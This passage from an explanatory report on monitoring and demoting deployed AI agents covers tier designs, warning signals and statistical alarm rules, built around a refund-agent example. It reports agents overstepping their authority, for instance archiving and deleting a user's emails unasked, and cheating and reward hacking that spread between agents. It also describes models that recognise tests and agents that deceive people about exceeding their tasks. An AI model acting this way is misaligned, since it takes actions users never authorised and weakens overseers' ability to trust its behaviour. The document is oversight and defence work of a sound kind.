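*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to permission. Reducing an agent's autonomy requires no authorisation, but a person must authorise each increase, and the agent never sets its own level.

Demoting an agent after one bad event doesn't suit every claim. A refund agent that makes a serious error in 1 of every 20,000 cases comfortably meets the retailer's standard, but at 1,000 cases a day it will make one about every 20 days. If the retailer treated each of these as a critical error under Bara's rules, the agent would lose the top level soon after reaching it and would almost never complete the eight clean cycles needed to return. One event is a sound trigger when it contradicts a claim that something cannot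 happen, or when nobody can explain it, but for a claim about a rate the retailer has to count errors.

Outsiders can also exploit a system that is easy to demote. Shajari describes an *authority-denial attack*, in which someone feeds a system alarming evidence so that it keeps losing its permissions. A customer whose claims the agent keeps refusing might think a tired human clerk would be easier to persuade, and could learn which messages trigger a demotion. Shajari suggests acting at once on clear security breaches and seeking corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous.

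Even without an attacker, an agent near the limit can repeatedly lose and regain autonomy. Suppose the retailer used a correction rate of 2% as the bar for both gaining and losing autonomy, and judged it each day on 200 audited cases. An agent whose true rate stayed at 2% would exceed the bar on about 37% of days. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means requiring a better record to gain autonomy than to keep it. Similarly, a household thermostat might switch the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that it doesn't keep switching at 20°C. The drawback is that an agent between the two bars keeps a permission that the retailer would refuse to a new agent with the same record.

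### Four published designs

Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice has the most explicit promotion rule. An agent moves up a tier in a given skill when it meets these conditions and a person records an authorisation:

- **C1**: the correction rate in the latest window of outputs is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **C2**: the latest rate is also at or below a fixed ceiling.
- **Q1**: if a validated automatic scorer is available, a set proportion of the outputs reach an acceptable score.

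Demotion is automatic when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs becomes too high. C1 suits an agent that is still learning. A refund agent that holds steady at 2% would pass C1 only by chance, slightly less than half the time, even if 2% is a good rate. The reverse of C1 would be an equally poor regression criterion, because a steady agent would fail it about as often.

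The demotion rule does not cover one of the readiness assumptions. Weber and Taneja say that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they want operators to monitor this, but neither demotion trigger responds to it. The correction rate also becomes harder to measure in the top tier, where people step in only for exceptions and most outputs get no human review.

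Their pilot compared ways of producing professional advice and never promoted or demoted an agent, so it did not test any of these rules. Each arm had 40 to 60 prompts, and a second language model scored the answers on six qualities. Preparing the agent with material on an expert's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the questions moved to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. Switching to another way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. These results support watching each quality separately.

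AWS's design also keeps a high average from hiding a safety failure. It gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, with accuracy counting for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks elsewhere would still get 80, enough to stay in the second-highest tier. AWS therefore demotes any agent whose safety score falls below a separate floor, whatever its total score, though it gives no value for the floor. Detecting an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the agent's input also triggers demotion.

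| Tier | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter | Lowest score to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | Read and list | None; every agent starts here | None |
| T2, supervised | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, trusted | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged | 76 | 71 |
| T4, autonomous | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

The five-point gap is the hysteresis. To move up, an agent must also stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window, which AWS calls sustained performance. The refund agent would complete 50 actions in 72 minutes or less. Even if it made ten times as many serious errors as the retailer allows, it would usually make none in that window.

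At high autonomy, nobody reviews the agent's proposals, so there are no human verdicts to measure it by. AWS handles this problem better than Weber and Taneja do. Its design mixes artificial cases, for which the correct behaviour is known, into live traffic and checks which tools the agent uses on them. When safety falls below the floor, the design also reinstalls the last stable version of the agent, so it rolls back both the version and the autonomy. AWS offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template and reports no trial of them.

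AWS gives each agent a single tier, so a demotion affects everything it does, while Weber and Taneja demote one skill at a time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that repairs cloud network faults and sets autonomy separately for each category of incident. Promotion requires sustained results on several measures, including the success rate and how often engineers override the agent. If failures in one category pass a limit within a set period, the agent drops to a lower level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. A pattern of human overrides prompts a review, which may lead to demotion.

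The smaller a category is, the less a change in it moves the overall rate. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 1,000 daily requests are disputed charges, and their correction rate jumps from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%. A limit for disputed charges alone would show the problem much more clearly, although 200 random audits a day would include only about ten of these cases. A model update that makes the agent slightly worse at everything may stay within every category's limit but still show up in the overall rate. The retailer therefore needs both kinds of limit, as in Malik's design.

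Malik's system runs in production and resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories by itself. Fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair. These results cover the system as a whole, and Malik publishes neither the demotion thresholds nor a count of demotions, so readers can't tell whether the demotion rules worked.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) focuses on the quality of the evidence. It proposes five levels for coding agents, from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. Each level above L0 has an evidence gate. At L2, for example, the agent may hand back work without step-by-step approval only if every claim it makes about that work is independently supported or flagged. An agent automatically loses its level when a measure crosses its threshold in tests or production data, for instance after a model upgrade.

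Khan and K S haven't tested the gates, but they measured how far ordinary use falls short of them. In 45 sessions by one developer, they estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) with no check in between. For L3, where agents build on each other's work, they propose that at least 95% of completed items should have proof, compared with 42.2% in the developer's sessions.

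Even that figure is too high, because the prototype records that a test ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. A readiness criterion built on this measure could promote an agent whose code fails every test, and the matching regression criterion would not demote it. The refund agent would have the same problem if its log recorded "refund issued" whenever it sent a payment request, even if the bank rejected the request. The retailer should compare the log with the bank's records before using either to judge the agent, and it has to start keeping both before the promotion, while clerks are still there to explain the discrepancies.

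## Choosing the signals to watch

Suppose the supplier replaces the refund agent's model on a Sunday night, and the new model is too generous to customers who complain loudly. The retailer's change record would show the new version immediately. By Monday evening the average refund would have gone up. Auditors would correct more cases over the following days, and the finance team might query the total at the end of the month. Customers would probably never mention it. The version number is the earliest of these signals but a vague one, since most new versions do no harm. The finance team's total is strong evidence, but it arrives after the refunds have been paid.

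An operator therefore needs several signals with different weaknesses. These are the main candidates.

| Signal | What it shows | When it comes | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and near misses | The agent hurt someone, or would have without luck or a safeguard | Near misses first, harm last | Whatever nobody reports | A quiet month may be chance |
| Actions outside the agent's authority | The agent does things nobody allowed | At once, if software compares the log with the permissions | Bad use of permissions the agent does have | The written permissions may differ from what the operator meant |
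| Corrections by reviewers | How often people disagree with the agent | Within a day, though a trend takes longer | Errors that reviewers overlook | Tired reviewers make the agent look better |
| Seeded cases | Whether reviewers, or the agent, reach a known answer | As often as the operator plants them | Errors nobody thought to plant | Someone may recognise the test |
| Drift in inputs or behaviour | Today's cases differ from those behind the evidence | Often before any error | New tricks in ordinary-looking requests | Harmless seasonal changes look the same |
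| Alerts from a monitoring model | A second model finds something suspicious | Within seconds or minutes | Whatever that model cannot recognise | An update to the monitor changes the count |
| Loss of a monitor | Evidence has stopped arriving | At once, if someone checks | A monitor that runs but works badly | A brief network fault looks like a serious loss |
| Change of model, prompt or tool | Old evidence may no longer apply | Before the first affected case | Changes the supplier does not announce | Most changes do no harm |

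### Harm, near misses and overstepping

Harm is the clearest evidence that an agent should have less autonomy, but it can take a long time to show up. If the refund agent makes one serious error every ten days, the auditors' random sample will catch one about every 50 days.

Near misses are more common than severe harm. If a clerk cancels a mistaken $700 refund during the one-day hold, nobody loses anything, but the agent has made the same mistake as if the refund had gone through. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents so far. About 41% describe no real damage and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm, a ratio of about twelve to one. The ratio is rough because nobody has verified the reports and a language model rated their severity. Still, an operator that counts only severe harm ignores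 most of its evidence of the agent's mistakes.

An agent can exceed its authority without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. She has lost nothing she wanted, but she did not ask for this, and next time the agent might delete something important.

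The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction does not cover. It also includes something, such as a message or a file, that puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The agent can take the forbidden action but does not need it to finish. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Another language model judged the runs, and a person who judged 100 of them again agreed with it about overstepping in 97.

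An operator that watched only for direct harm to safety or privacy would have missed the 36.6% of overstepping that happened in tasks where it did no such harm. Checking whether the agent had finished the job would not help either, because 19.1% of the completed runs included overstepping.

Software can catch the simplest cases of overreach by comparing the agent's log with a list of permitted actions. It will not catch an agent that is allowed to edit customers' addresses and changes one when the customer only asked about a parcel. A person or a monitoring model has to judge cases like this, and a person's approval is weak evidence that an action was within bounds. In one condition of an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts.

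The order of an agent's steps may give an earlier warning. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in business settings work out what they are authorised to do. In more than 99% of runs, the agent looked something up before acting, but not always the policy. Two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol, read the policy before acting in 93% of runs. Where the action was not authorised, Astra did harm before it had enough evidence in 7.2% of runs and Sol in 9.7%, compared with 32.8% across all models. The retailer could log whether the refund agent opens the refund policy before each payment. A drop in how often it does so might show up before the wrong payments do.

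Another possible signal is how often the agent asks for guidance. Zhang and colleagues found overstepping in 14.0% of runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after they adjusted for the model, framework, effort and subject area. An agent that used to ask and has stopped therefore deserves a closer look, although the finding does not prove that asking prevents overstepping.

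### Corrections and seeded cases

The correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers notice, ignoring good decisions that reviewers change by accident. It can therefore fall because the agent has improved or because tired reviewers are noticing fewer errors.

Planted cases with known answers, or *seeded cases*, tell these two explanations apart. Suppose the retailer plants 50 decisions that contain an error.

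| Situation | Agent's error rate | Share of errors reviewers catch | Correction rate | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 40 of 50 |
| The agent improves | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 40 of 50 |
| The reviewers tire | 2.5% | 40% | 1% | 20 of 50 |
| The agent gets worse and the reviewers tire | 5% | 40% | 2% | 20 of 50 |

In the last row, the agent makes twice as many errors as at launch, but the correction rate is the same. Dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors found gives the true error rate (2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%), provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

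If the retailer planted five errors a day among the auditors' 200 cases, it would have 50 after ten days. Auditors who normally catch 80% would usually find between 34 and 46 of them, so a result of 20 would clearly show that their catch rate had fallen. A fall from 80% to 70% would be hard to distinguish from luck over ten days, so detecting it would require a longer count.

The retailer has to leave planted cases out of the correction rate, because four planted errors on top of four real ones would nearly double it. In the approval phase, the payment system must refuse to pay a planted refund even if a clerk approves it. The best errors to plant are the agent's own past mistakes, including a few serious ones, since auditors who are good at spotting a wrong amount may be bad at spotting a wrong account. Some planted cases should contain no error. If auditors start rejecting those, the correction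 rate has risen because the auditors have become stricter.

Planted errors should also stay out of any record that the agent learns from. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's reward hack, a way of cheating on a task to pass an automated check, even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent that reads old refund cases for guidance could copy a planted error in the same way, even if it is labeled as a mistake.

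### Working out what to expect

Four corrections in a day mean little unless the retailer knows how many to expect. The simplest estimate comes from the previous phase, which for corrections is the 2% from the approval phase. The retailer can find the normal level of its other signals by switching them on during the shadow and approval phases. If the monitoring model raises 30 alerts a day while clerks are still reading every case, the clerks can check how many are real.

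This does not work for a new model, which has no record yet. OpenAI described one answer in June 2026, called *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details.
2. Cut each one off just before one of the model's replies and have the new model write that reply.
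3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a way of measuring each kind, and use its rate in the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in exactly the same way and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so when the forecast was 10 in 100,000, the true rate was typically about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a factor of 21.

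Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. But for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the old rate did. The team had revised these forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the results. For the retailer, this suggests using last month's rate as the expected level while the agent stays the same, and replaying old requests when the supplier changes the model.

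Replay is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an untested agent should not issue real payments and a fake payment system may behave differently from the real one. Such mismatches caused most of the largest errors in the ChatGPT study. Williams and colleagues estimate that without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They then replayed roughly 120,000 sessions of coding agents used by OpenAI staff, with a second model simulating the tools' responses. At first, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

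The retailer could replay last month's 30,000 requests and have auditors mark a random sample of the results. If the forecast were 2% and the error were the size of OpenAI's median error, the true rate would be 1.3% or 3%, and half of OpenAI's forecasts missed by more than that. The replay would be much less useful for estimating serious errors, because even an agent at the retailer's limit would make only about three in 30,000 cases. Even with far more data, OpenAI does not expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The retailer also can't learn from old requests how customers will behave once they learn that complaining loudly works.

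Whatever the source of the expected level, the retailer should record it with the definition and dates it is based on, and should not change it after launch, so that slow drift stays visible.

### Drift, monitors and changes

Drift in inputs is easy to measure because nobody has to judge each case. The retailer can count requests by type, country and amount, and compare the counts with those from the approval phase. Drift in behaviour is a change in what the agent does with similar requests, such as how many it refuses or hands over to a clerk.

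Behaviour can drift even when the version number stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which explains some unknown part of the variation. But drift alone does not show whether the agent has got worse. At the retailer, a drift signal would go off every January, so drift is a better reason to audit more cases than to send the agent back a phase.

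A monitoring model reads the agent's log and flags anything suspicious. It can read every case, which auditors cannot, but like them it needs checking. Britain's AI Security Institute used one to measure cheating in its own tests. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, the institute ran it on examples that people had already identified, and it still treats the measured rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise presents its counts of cheating as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. The retailer can use seeded logs to estimate how much its own monitor misses, and should repeat this whenever the agent's model changes. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, detection accuracy depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent. Upgrading the agent can therefore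 make an unchanged monitor less accurate.

A problem may be growing even when the number of alerts is steady. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. For refunds, the money involved is worth recording as well as the number of cases.

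Asking an agent about its behavior is no substitute for monitoring it. When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

If the monitor stops working, the dashboard shows no alerts, just as it does when all is well. The retailer can tell the two apart by sending a harmless test event every hour that should raise an alert. Auditors are monitors too. If some are off sick and the rest check only 60 cases instead of 200, the retailer loses most of its evidence about corrections, even though the dashboard still shows a correction rate.

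Changes to the system give the earliest warning. One overall score is not enough to clear a new model, because one kind of harmful content can increase while another decreases. In the OpenAI data, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while content in the violent-wrongdoing category fell from 35.2 to 19.7. The software around the model also matters. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the agent frameworks and in 18.9% in the third. A retailer should therefore record a move to a new framework as a change, even if the model stays the same, along with any changes to its refund policy or the auditors' instructions.

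### What published rates can predict

The rate published by Zhang and colleagues is a poor guide to the expected level in ordinary work, because they built every task around a pressure to overstep, and most refund requests contain none. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. If the refund agent overstepped at their rate of 19.2%, clerks in the approval phase would have seen 192 cases a day. The rate could also be too low for some deployments, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, and their tasks were short.

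METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. (These are not the 44 cases behind the overstepping tasks.) METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of the incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if it had been applied.

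The 44 incidents cannot be used to calculate a rate, because METR does not know how many tasks the agents performed. METR also picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents from 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the ranking.

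| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models next to each other in this table may not differ. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, and a retailer choosing between them would have good reason to prefer the top one or to supervise the bottom one more closely.

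Even a large gap between models may not carry over to another kind of misbehaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash is last in Gray Swan's ranking, but when Zhang and colleagues put agents under ordinary, non-malicious pressure in matched tasks, it overstepped in 21.6% of runs, less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (25.1%) or GLM 5.3 (28.7%). A rate for an agent working alone is also a poor guide to one that shares notes with other agents. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

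Published rates are more useful for deciding what to watch than for setting the expected level, which still has to come from a retailer's own cases. In the matched tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A retailer that checked for overstepping only where it suspected an attack would miss the cases that occur under ordinary pressure.

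### Gaming and under-reporting

Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of its models. That may be due more to how much Anthropic discloses than to how its models behave. Ranking companies by number of incidents would penalise Anthropic for disclosing them.

The retailer's staff are in a similar position. If a clerk reports a near miss, she may set off a rollback, and then she and her colleagues would have to approve 1,000 refunds a day again and her manager would lose the savings. The signal can fail without either of them lying, because if they decide a near miss was too minor to write up, the number of reports will fall just as it would if the agent had improved.

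The signals that trigger a rollback should depend as little as possible on what people choose to report. When a clerk cancels a large refund during the one-day hold, the payment system records it whether or not she files a report. Software can choose which cases to audit, so that nobody steers the auditors towards easy ones. The auditors can also report to someone whose budget does not depend on the agent. Voluntary reports are still the best way to learn about problems nobody has thought to measure, and the retailer will get more of them if rollbacks do not depend on the number of reports.

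Staff can also reject good decisions. A clerk who fears that the agent will take her job has a reason to do so, and the seeded cases that contain no error would show whether she does.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. But in tests for scheming and cheating, the model's reasoning referred to the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use.

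Training may make benchmark results less reliable as signals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

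The retailer's best defence is to build planted requests from real ones, keeping the typing errors and half-remembered order numbers, and then compare the agent's error rates on planted and ordinary requests. An agent that gets 2.5% of ordinary requests wrong should make seven or eight mistakes in 300 equally hard planted ones. If it makes none, either the planted requests are too easy or the agent can recognise them, and either way the retailer should stop relying on them.

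### A selection for the refund agent

Every extra signal costs money to maintain and adds another chance of a false alarm, so the retailer should keep the list short. It could base its regression criteria on six:

1. Serious errors, and large refunds that clerks cancel during the hold. Auditors read every refund over $500 as well as their random sample.
2. Actions that the agent's permissions rule out. Software compares the agent's log with the bank's and the account system's records every day. A single one is enough.
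3. The correction rate in the random sample, both overall and for each type of request.
4. The share of planted errors that auditors find, at five a day. Without this the retailer can't interpret the correction rate.
5. Missing evidence, which means a failed hourly test alert or a day with too few audits.
6. Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the framework that runs it. This is the only signal on the list that can arrive before the agent has handled a single case badly.

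The retailer uses drift and the monitoring model's alerts only to pick extra cases for the auditors, because it doesn't yet know how many problems the monitor misses and knows that January's data will look unusual. It leaves these extra cases out of the correction rate because they are not a random sample.

The list leaves out customer satisfaction because it would probably have gone up in the week when the new model was paying everyone who complained.

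## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Three of the retailer's six signals need no calculation, because a single action outside the agent's permissions, silent monitor or change of model is enough to act on. The other three, serious errors, corrections and missed planted errors, also occur when nothing has changed, so the retailer has to decide how many are too many. A low threshold causes false alarms, which are rollbacks of an agent that has not become worse, while a high one leaves a worse agent running for longer. Some rules give a much better tradeoff than others from the same 200 audits a day.

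### Serious errors

An agent whose true rate is 1 serious error in 10,000 cases has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of getting through n cases without one. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 cases. This is an example of the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut by which n cases without an error support a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. The retailer's 30,000 clean drafts from the approval phase therefore only just support its claim. If clerks had found one serious error, the retailer would have needed about 47,000 cases to support it.

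Even good agents often fail this test. An agent that makes serious errors at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without one.

Evidence against the claim can arrive much sooner. If auditors find a serious error in the first 500 cases they check, the claim is already in trouble, because an agent at the permitted rate would produce one that early only 4.9% of the time. But a single error can't remain the trigger for ever. By 10,000 audited cases, the same agent would have made at least one serious error with 63% probability, and by 30,000 with 95%. The number of errors that counts as evidence has to grow with the number of cases:

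| Serious errors found | Evidence against the claim if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 cases |
| 2 | 3,500 cases |
| 3 | 8,100 cases |
| 4 | 13,600 cases |

An agent at the permitted rate has just under a 5% chance of meeting each row's condition, but if the retailer applies all four rows, the agent has about a 13% chance of meeting at least one. The table is also of little use for judging an agent that was sound for its first 20,000 cases and then got worse.

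A moving window handles that better. Suppose the criterion is two serious errors within any 3,500 randomly audited cases, which is about two and a half weeks of audits. An agent with half the permitted error rate would trigger it about once every two years, and one at the limit about once every seven months. An agent with ten times the permitted rate would trigger it after ten days on average, having made about ten serious errors in all. The auditors who read every refund over $500 will find some of those errors sooner, but the retailer should count them separately.

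### Corrections in a single day

Corrections are common enough to count daily. With 200 audits and a correction rate of 2%, the retailer expects four a day.

| Roll back after a day with at least | False alarms at 2% | Chance per day of an alarm at 3% | Chance per day of an alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corrections | One in 20 days | 25% | 79% |
| 10 corrections | One in 134 days | 8% | 55% |
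| 12 corrections | One in 3½ years | 2% | 30% |

The first rule has a false-alarm chance of just under 5% each day, the level used in many scientific studies. But a study usually applies its test once, and the retailer applies this rule every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 78%.

Repeating a test on recent or growing data also makes false alarms more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied products whose quality a language model scores continuously. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

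### Planned looks and Wald's test

Clinical trials solve this problem by setting a stricter threshold for each planned look at the data than they would for a single test. Statisticians call these thresholds *group-sequential boundaries*. Stuart Pocock published a version in 1977 that is equally strict at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published another in 1979 that is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end.

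The retailer could use either boundary when it tries out a new model for four weeks in the approval phase. Clerks check 7,000 cases a week, and the retailer looks at the running total every Friday. Four ordinary tests at the 5% level would give a 12.6% chance of at least one false alarm over the month. Either boundary lowers that chance to 5%, counting false alarms in both directions.

| Week | Corrections expected at 2% | Pocock: stop at | O'Brien and Fleming: stop at |
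|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 168 | 188 |
| 2 | 280 | 320 | 328 |
| 3 | 420 | 468 | 468 |
| 4 | 560 | 616 | 608 |

Pocock's limits catch a bad model sooner. O'Brien and Fleming's limits allow the same excess, 48 corrections, at every look, so one unlucky week rarely ends the trial. They are also a little better at detecting a small decline at the end of the trial. Pocock's limits probably suit the retailer better, since it loses little by stopping a trial early.

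Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every case. The tester keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. For the refund agent, these could be correction rates of 5% and 2%. A correction is 2.5 times as likely at the 5% rate, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.916, to the score. A sound case is slightly less likely at that rate (95% against 98%), so it subtracts 0.031. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test ends when the score reaches +2.94 or −2.94. That takes about 200 cases on average, compared with about 400 for a test with a fixed sample size.

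Wald's test suits a single decision, such as whether a new model is good enough. It is less suitable for continuous monitoring because the score keeps falling while the agent performs well. After a month at 2%, or 6,000 audited cases, the score would be about −73 if nobody had stopped the test. If the rate then rose to 5%, the score would take 22 days just to get back to zero.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with a simple change: the score never goes below zero. The method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For the refund agent, it works like this:

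1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 0.916 for each correction.
3. Subtract 0.031 for each sound case, but stop at 0.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 11.5.

About 30 sound cases cancel out one correction. At a rate of 2%, corrections are 50 cases apart on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 5% they are 20 cases apart, and the score rises by an average of 0.0163 per case. Dividing 11.5 by 0.0163 gives an average delay of about 700 audited cases. (A closer approximation gives 660, or 3.3 days.)

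*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) states that a CUSUM with threshold b averages at least e^b cases between false alarms. For a threshold of 11.5, that is nearly 100,000 audited cases, or 500 days. This lower bound holds for a wide range of data and is very conservative here. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) offers an approximation by Reynolds and Stoumbos as an alternative to simulation. For the same threshold, that approximation estimates the average at about 11 million cases, or 150 years. It also implies that a threshold of 6.8 would be enough for an average of 100,000 cases.

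| Rule | Time between false alarms at 2% | Delay at 5% | Delay at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 corrections in a day | 134 days | 1.8 days | 12 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.8 | 500 days | 1.9 days | 15 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 11.5 | 150 years | 3.3 days | 2 months |
| CUSUM designed for 3%, threshold 5.2 | 500 days | 2.4 days | 10 days |

All the figures are averages. With a threshold of 6.8, the CUSUM detects a jump to 5% about as fast as the daily count does, with roughly a quarter as many false alarms, because it carries evidence over from previous days. No method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms if the cases are independent and the two rates are correct.

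At 3%, corrections are 33 cases apart, and the 30 or so sound cases needed to cancel each one usually arrive in time. The version with a threshold of 11.5 therefore hardly reacts, and in two months the agent would make about 600 extra mistakes. The weights in the last row, designed for a rise from 2% to 3% (add 0.405, subtract 0.010), help, but detection still takes ten days because each case carries little information about so small a rise. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates detection time by dividing the logarithm of 1/(false-alarm rate) by the information each case carries. An audited case carries about seven times as much information about a jump to 5% as about a rise to 3%, so the smaller rise takes many more cases to detect under any rule.

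Hospitals use the same weights to monitor surgery. Because a CUSUM score means little to most people who read it, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, plot the number of complications above or below expectation and colour the stretches where the CUSUM detects a change. The retailer's managers would probably find "31 more corrections than expected since Tuesday" easier to act on than a score of 11.5. The method also works within a single task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to return an agent to an earlier checkpoint before it delivers its answer.

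### Tests that stay valid whenever someone looks

A CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, but if it runs long enough, a false alarm is certain. *Anytime-valid* methods instead limit the chance of ever raising one.

The test works like a series of bets by someone who starts with $1 and bets that the correction rate is above 2%. Each correction multiplies the balance by 2.5, and each sound case multiplies it by about 0.969. If the true rate is 2%, these bets are fair, because 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 is about 1. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how often the retailer checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that an alarm set at 1/α has a false-alarm chance of at most α, whenever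 monitoring stops.

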